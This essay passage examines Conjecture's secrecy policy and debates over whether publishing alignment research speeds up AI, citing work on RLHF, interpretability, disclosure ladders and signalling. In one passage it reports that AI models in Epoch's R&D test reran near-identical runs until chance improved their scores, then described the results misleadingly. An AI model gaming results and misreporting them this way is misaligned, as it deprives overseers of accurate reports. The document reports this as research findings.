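The clearest practical problem the critics identified was that they could not evaluate "cognitive emulation", the research plan Conjecture had turned to in November 2022, because the company was withholding details under its infohazard policy. The plan aimed to build AI systems with known limits that reason in human-like steps, so that people could follow how they reach an answer. Current models may produce a good answer by a process that nobody understands. The critics found the plan extremely ambitious. They reported that readers had asked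 for a concrete research path and the assumptions behind the plan, and that Conjecture had not answered them.

Keeping a research plan secret does more harm than hiding a training trick, because other people have to decide whether to fund the plan, join it or give up a competing plan for it. The critics suggested that Conjecture publish more technical detail unless it had specific hazards in mind, in which case it should show the plan to a small number of trusted researchers. Conjecture's rules already called for consulting trusted outsiders when a team wanted to publish something, but not for having them assess a plan that would stay secret.

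Secrecy also made Conjecture's results hard to interpret. A commenter who knew some of the founders from EleutherAI thought that only a few of the company's public posts were as good as expected, but could not tell whether to blame the information policy, the usual troubles of a startup or the difficulty of the research. The commenter also said that outside experts might help the cognitive emulation work, since Conjecture seemed to be trying to do cognitive science entirely in-house.

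Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They said it attacked outdated strategies and described private conversations too vaguely for them to respond. They also rejected the idea that the company was closed. In August 2022 they had discussed their strategy with the team of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, and with about 15 people who helped direct its grants. They considered this a deeper audit than almost any other AI safety organisation had undergone, and offered to publish the discussions if the other participants agreed. They offered to debate anyone and proposed that every AI organisation answer a questionnaire about its plans.

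The audit is a reasonable answer to a general charge of secretiveness. But it took place about three months before Conjecture turned to cognitive emulation, so nobody can have learned much from it about the plan the critics wanted to examine. Conjecture complained that the critics had not engaged with its current direction, and they replied that there was little public information about it. The company's response did not discuss the infohazard policy or the fact that only Leahy could see every project.

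### The end of the company

Conjecture later described its approach more fully. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, an online digest of Leahy's public statements, the February 2024 company update *2 Years* (Leahy, 2024) explained that Conjecture wanted to divide cognitive tasks into small building blocks and combine language models with ordinary software. The company expected such a system to be worse than the best chatbots at some creative tasks, but hoped it would follow a fixed sequence of steps more reliably. In December, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) set out a plan for 2025 and beyond, which the digest describes as a proposal to apply established software practices, such as written specifications and testing, to AI.

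The roadmap thus gave outsiders an outline of the plan, but only two years after Conjecture had adopted it. Little in the digest's account sounds hazardous. Outsiders can't tell whether Conjecture withheld the dangerous details or had fewer of them than its secrecy had suggested.

In the same month, Conjecture was promoting a product called Tactics, with tutorials on using it to build a text-based game and a simple web app. The digest reports a further turn towards products in 2025 and links it to a funding shortage and commercial competition. Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was coming to an end. He joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* lists him as its US executive director, working on policy.

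Commercial pressure therefore seems to have changed the company's research, as the critics had feared, but there is no public evidence that it weakened the infohazard policy. There is also no known public statement confirming that the policy was still in force in 2026 or explaining what happened to the projects it covered. If the rule on release still applies, anyone who wants to publish an old secret will have to find and persuade every former member of the project.

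## How much publication speeds up AI, and what can be shared safely

Conjecture's case for secrecy began with the premise that alignment research will produce ways to make AI more capable. This effect is called spillover, and researchers have argued most about the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly.

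### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He expected the simple version to fail eventually, because people can't reliably judge what a very capable system is doing, but he thought researchers had to build it before they could study those failures. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) argues that this benefit outweighed the harm from speeding up AI. He expected safety researchers to contribute only a small part of total AI progress, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to speed it up. He made a "wild" guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

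Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI one to four weeks closer, but one commenter put the figure at 8 to 16 weeks. The commenter thought that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion to AI investment. This was 2–5% of the commenter's estimate of total AI investment for 2023, which was $200–500 billion. The commenter chose the higher figure because this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does.

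Both figures are for the whole ChatGPT release, and it is unclear how much of either to credit to RLHF. OpenAI had trained one model to imitate the answers reviewers rated highest, and had used RLHF to train its successor. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF model was only modestly better. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it had a free, easy chat interface and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Another participant had tested both generations and found the newer one clearly better at conversation, but OpenAI may have changed other things between them. The first commenter later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had apparently been released without RLHF, and considered it commercially unviable because it behaved so badly. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

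Someone else objected that if other developers would have invented RLHF anyway, Christiano's work was at best neutral. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. That is fair, but if others would soon have done the work, its benefit to alignment was also only a head start.

RLHF shows that alignment research can spill over into capabilities, but it is weaker evidence that publication causes the spillover. A rule against publishing papers would not have stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from using the method. OpenAI's own staff developed it and built it into the company's products. According to the first commenter, the only other lab with its own RLHF system before ChatGPT was Anthropic, which many of the same people had joined.

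### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability is a better test, because outsiders have used its published findings. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described three routes from interpretability to capabilities. A finding might directly improve a model, it might give somebody the idea for an improvement, or interpretability tools might let developers test changes faster. They knew of no example of the first route. For the second they had two, both papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's research on induction heads had motivated them. (Induction heads are parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever followed it.)

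The forum post *Interpretability externalities case study* describes one such paper, which introduced an architecture called H3 in December 2022. Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which needs four times as much computation when the text doubles in length. H3's designers proposed a substitute that needs only slightly more than twice as much. Another team then built on H3 to make an architecture called Hyena, and also cited the work on induction heads.

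Chan replied that, as far as he knew, no advance inspired by interpretability had made it into state-of-the-art models. He didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much in either direction. So few new architectures succeed that each case provides little evidence, but a single success could have a very large effect. Hobbhahn and Chan made a similar point about publishing in general, that the harmlessness of five minor papers is little evidence of what a major one would do.

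There may be more spillover than Chan's answer suggests. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts credits the sustained study of attention mechanisms with "numerous fundamental improvements". Potts counts this in the field's favour and wants more methods that lead from analysis to better models. These studies are often informal, and mainstream researchers did many of them. They therefore show that understanding models can help improve them, but not how much alignment researchers have contributed.

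Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability had produced few capabilities advances because it wasn't yet good enough to be useful for much. One researcher in the discussion went further, saying that "it's all one tech tree" and that anyone who understands a network well enough to align it will also understand it well enough to improve it. If so, the fact that past publications did little harm is poor evidence about future ones.

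Other participants still favoured publishing. One argued that publication helps interpretability catch up with capabilities, which far more people work on. Another quoted the argument that interpretability will improve through thousands of small contributions to shared software, as other technical tools have. On this view, having capabilities arrive six months early would be worth it if everyone could look inside their models five years from now. The argument is plausible for tools, which need many users, but less so for a theoretical insight that a small group could develop alone.

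### What a day of acceleration costs

A publication that speeds AI up now may slow later progress by using up easy improvements. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023), Christiano considered this possibility for language-model agents, programs that have a model carry out a task step by step. Companies were already spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they neglected agents, easy improvements to agents would pile up until someone made them all at once, at a more dangerous time.

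He guessed that bringing AI forward by a day through better agents would return half a day of delay later on, and considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also guessed that a day of delay is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, because researchers can then study the dangerous systems themselves. The net effect, in days at today's value, is −1 + (days returned × value of a later day).

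| Days returned later | A later day is worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano's two main guesses cancel exactly, but the results from inputs he considered reasonable range from the loss of a full day to a clear gain, so the calculation doesn't settle whether to publish. He also thought agents were a relatively safe way to build powerful AI, because they work in steps that people can read. He tentatively guessed that improving them was good on balance, but he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding them up as a safety project.

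The time returned also depends on the field. Christiano reasoned that the average return must be zero, because if all AI progress happened a day sooner, AGI would arrive exactly a day sooner. He expected higher returns in neglected areas and negative ones in crowded areas. By this logic, the return for agents has probably fallen since 2023, because companies now invest heavily in them. He also thought the return was lower for work that makes language models more efficient. This matters for Conjecture because its five examples of presumed infohazards all concern training speed. If a hypothetical training shortcut returned 0.2 days for each day of acceleration, and later days were worth twice as much, the net loss would be 0.6 days per day of acceleration.

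Christiano was much more confident about publishing measurements of what existing models can and can't do. He guessed that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. Developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and governments respond mostly to evidence of dangerous capabilities. People who build models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so publication mostly informs everybody else.

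He called the ratio a wild guess, and he was defending the work of ARC Evals, an evaluation team he had helped start. The ratio applies to test tasks and results, and to small details of agent design that are hard to separate from them. It doesn't apply to new training methods, so someone could accept it and still want to keep those methods secret. But Conjecture's policy is broader than that, and many measurements would meet its test for starting a project as secret.

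### How long a secret lasts

Keeping a finding secret gains time only until somebody else discovers it. Christiano gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. It didn't spread widely at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and it didn't yet work very well. One person keeping it secret would have gained almost no time. But chain-of-thought prompting is an easy idea that anyone with access to a model can try, while a new training method takes more skill and computing power to find.

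AI systems could make rediscovery much faster. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. It compared their results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or could search the internet.

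Fable 5 did not improve on the baseline. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training, and at comparable training times the figure was 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until they got better scores by chance, then described the results misleadingly.

This suggests that a lab could still gain some time by keeping a new training method secret, at least from competitors who rely on AI to find it. But Epoch compared the AI systems with only one human method, and Owen and Bye noted that recent models do far better at the task than those of a year earlier would have. They also reported that newer models which had probably memorised the paper still failed to match it. If this holds for other methods, publishing an idea gives away less than Conjecture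 feared, because much of the work is in making it work. But a competitor with experienced engineers would probably do better than the AI systems did.

AI agents seem better at finding new uses for public ideas than at inventing new ones. In one contest, entrants try to train an image-recognition network as quickly as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) reports that in four of its five runs, Fable trained on small images first and larger ones later. This trick was standard in a related contest, but no public entry in this one had used it. The AI company Prime Intellect also tested agents without internet access and found that none invented a fundamentally new method. The agents' best results used ingredients similar to published ones.

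These results matter for Conjecture's rule against revealing interest in a published technique. The rule helps only while competitors lack the resources to try every published technique. Agents that can test known techniques with little effort would weaken that protection, even while truly new methods remain hard to rediscover. Small contests with quick scores suit agents, so the protection may last longer for techniques that only help at large scale.

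Commercial secrecy makes it harder to judge whether AI companies would make a discovery on their own. Navaie (2026) observed in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that academics share code and data earlier and more systematically than they used to, while companies keep the most capable systems behind "confidentiality walls". Leading companies can therefore use alignment researchers' publications while sharing little of their own work, which strengthens the case for secrecy. But they may already have made the same discoveries privately, as OpenAI had with chain-of-thought prompting, in which case withholding them would achieve little.

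### What rivals infer from a warning

A lab can speed up its rivals without revealing any method. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modelled a lab that finds verifiable evidence of a danger in its own AI system. Publishing a warning lets defenders reduce the risk. The warning's content doesn't reveal how advanced the lab is, but more advanced labs find such dangers more often, so a rival that sees the warning may conclude that it has fallen behind and speed up.

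The rival speeds up after at least some warnings if a sender with evidence of danger is likely enough to be ahead. The chance is high enough when the rival expects to gain more from catching up than it loses by rushing, including through the extra risk of an accident. In Ding's worked example, a rival that rushes gains 10 units if the sender is ahead and nothing if it isn't, and loses 6 units either way. The rival should therefore rush if it thinks the chance that the sender is ahead is above 60%. Among all labs with evidence of danger, 70% are ahead, so the rival speeds up after at least some warnings.

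Advanced labs have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In the example, 18% of advanced labs that find a danger publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others. As a result, the chance that a warning comes from an advanced lab falls from 70% to exactly 60%, the point at which the rival gains nothing on average by speeding up. The rival speeds up after 60.6% of warnings. If it always did, more advanced labs would stay silent, and warnings would no longer be worth reacting to.

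Ding then added a way for labs to report confidentially to defenders without the rival observing it. About a third of the advanced labs that report now use this channel, even though a confidential report lowers the risk of an accident by a third less than a public warning does. The rival speeds up after only 8.3% of public warnings, because if it did so more often, every advanced lab would report confidentially and a public warning would no longer be a sign of progress. The channel leads more labs to report dangers and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. Ding assumes that the channel never leaks, which Conjecture's own calculations suggest is optimistic.

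Conjecture's rule against revealing interest in a technique guards against the same kind of inference. Keeping quiet about which training technique it is using does much less harm than withholding a warning about a danger, because the warning would help defenders and news of the technique protects nobody. The rule helps only if competitors would take Conjecture's interest as a sign that the technique works, and they would have more reason to read a leading developer's interest that way than a small startup's.

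All of this is theory. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and OpenAI soon expanded its cybersecurity programme. Ding acknowledged that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that labs react to rumours. OpenAI says it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing that someone else had made a breakthrough.

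### Sharing part of a finding

Researchers can often publish the evidence for a safety claim without revealing everything a competitor would need to build a more capable system. Drug companies similarly publish trial protocols and side effects but keep their manufacturing processes secret. Navaie used this comparison to explain a four-level disclosure ladder for alignment research. At the most open level, researchers publish their code, data, tests and results. At the second, they remove details that would help someone build or misuse a capability, and record why. At the third, they give sensitive material only to vetted outsiders, who can try to reproduce the result. At the fourth, they announce that the material is restricted and why, and release it once the risk has fallen.

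The third level could provide some of the checking that secrecy prevents, though ordinary publication doesn't guarantee this checking. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. But the sample is tiny, and a paper can't cite a replication done after it was published.

Navaie also proposed a procedure for deciding what to withhold. A committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no ties to the study and at least one outside expert. It would have to write down who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm is, and whether redaction or limited access would be enough. It would then choose a level of restriction and set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. If any of these were missing, the committee could not approve the restriction.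 Its members would sign a public record of the decision, and anyone could appeal to a second committee with at least half new members.

Conjecture required almost none of this before making a project secret. Navaie's procedure would make secrecy easier to challenge, but competitors might learn from a public record of every restriction that a lab has found something worth hiding. Navaie thought researchers could reveal that a restriction exists without defeating its purpose, but in Ding's model even a warning with no technical detail can make a rival speed up. A possible compromise is to give the record to an independent body, which could check the lab's decisions without announcing each one. Ding suggested confidential logs of this kind for safety evaluations.

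Controlled access already exists, with limits on what outsiders can say. METR (2026), the evaluation organisation that grew out of ARC Evals, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR could examine the system much more closely than the public, but readers can't know what OpenAI might have refused to let it publish. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a December 2026 joint statement that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but withheld the methods and gave the public no evidence to check.

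Partial disclosure works best for claims about a particular system, such as a model's score on a safety test. General knowledge about how networks work is harder to disclose partially, because the same insight may help both alignment and capabilities. Redacting it would remove the part that other alignment researchers need. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended showing such foundational work to a small trusted circle first, and publishing lower-risk work, such as another example of a known mechanism, more widely. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers they consulted, thought the choice of project mattered more than the rules for publishing it. In his view, most research that would directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing.
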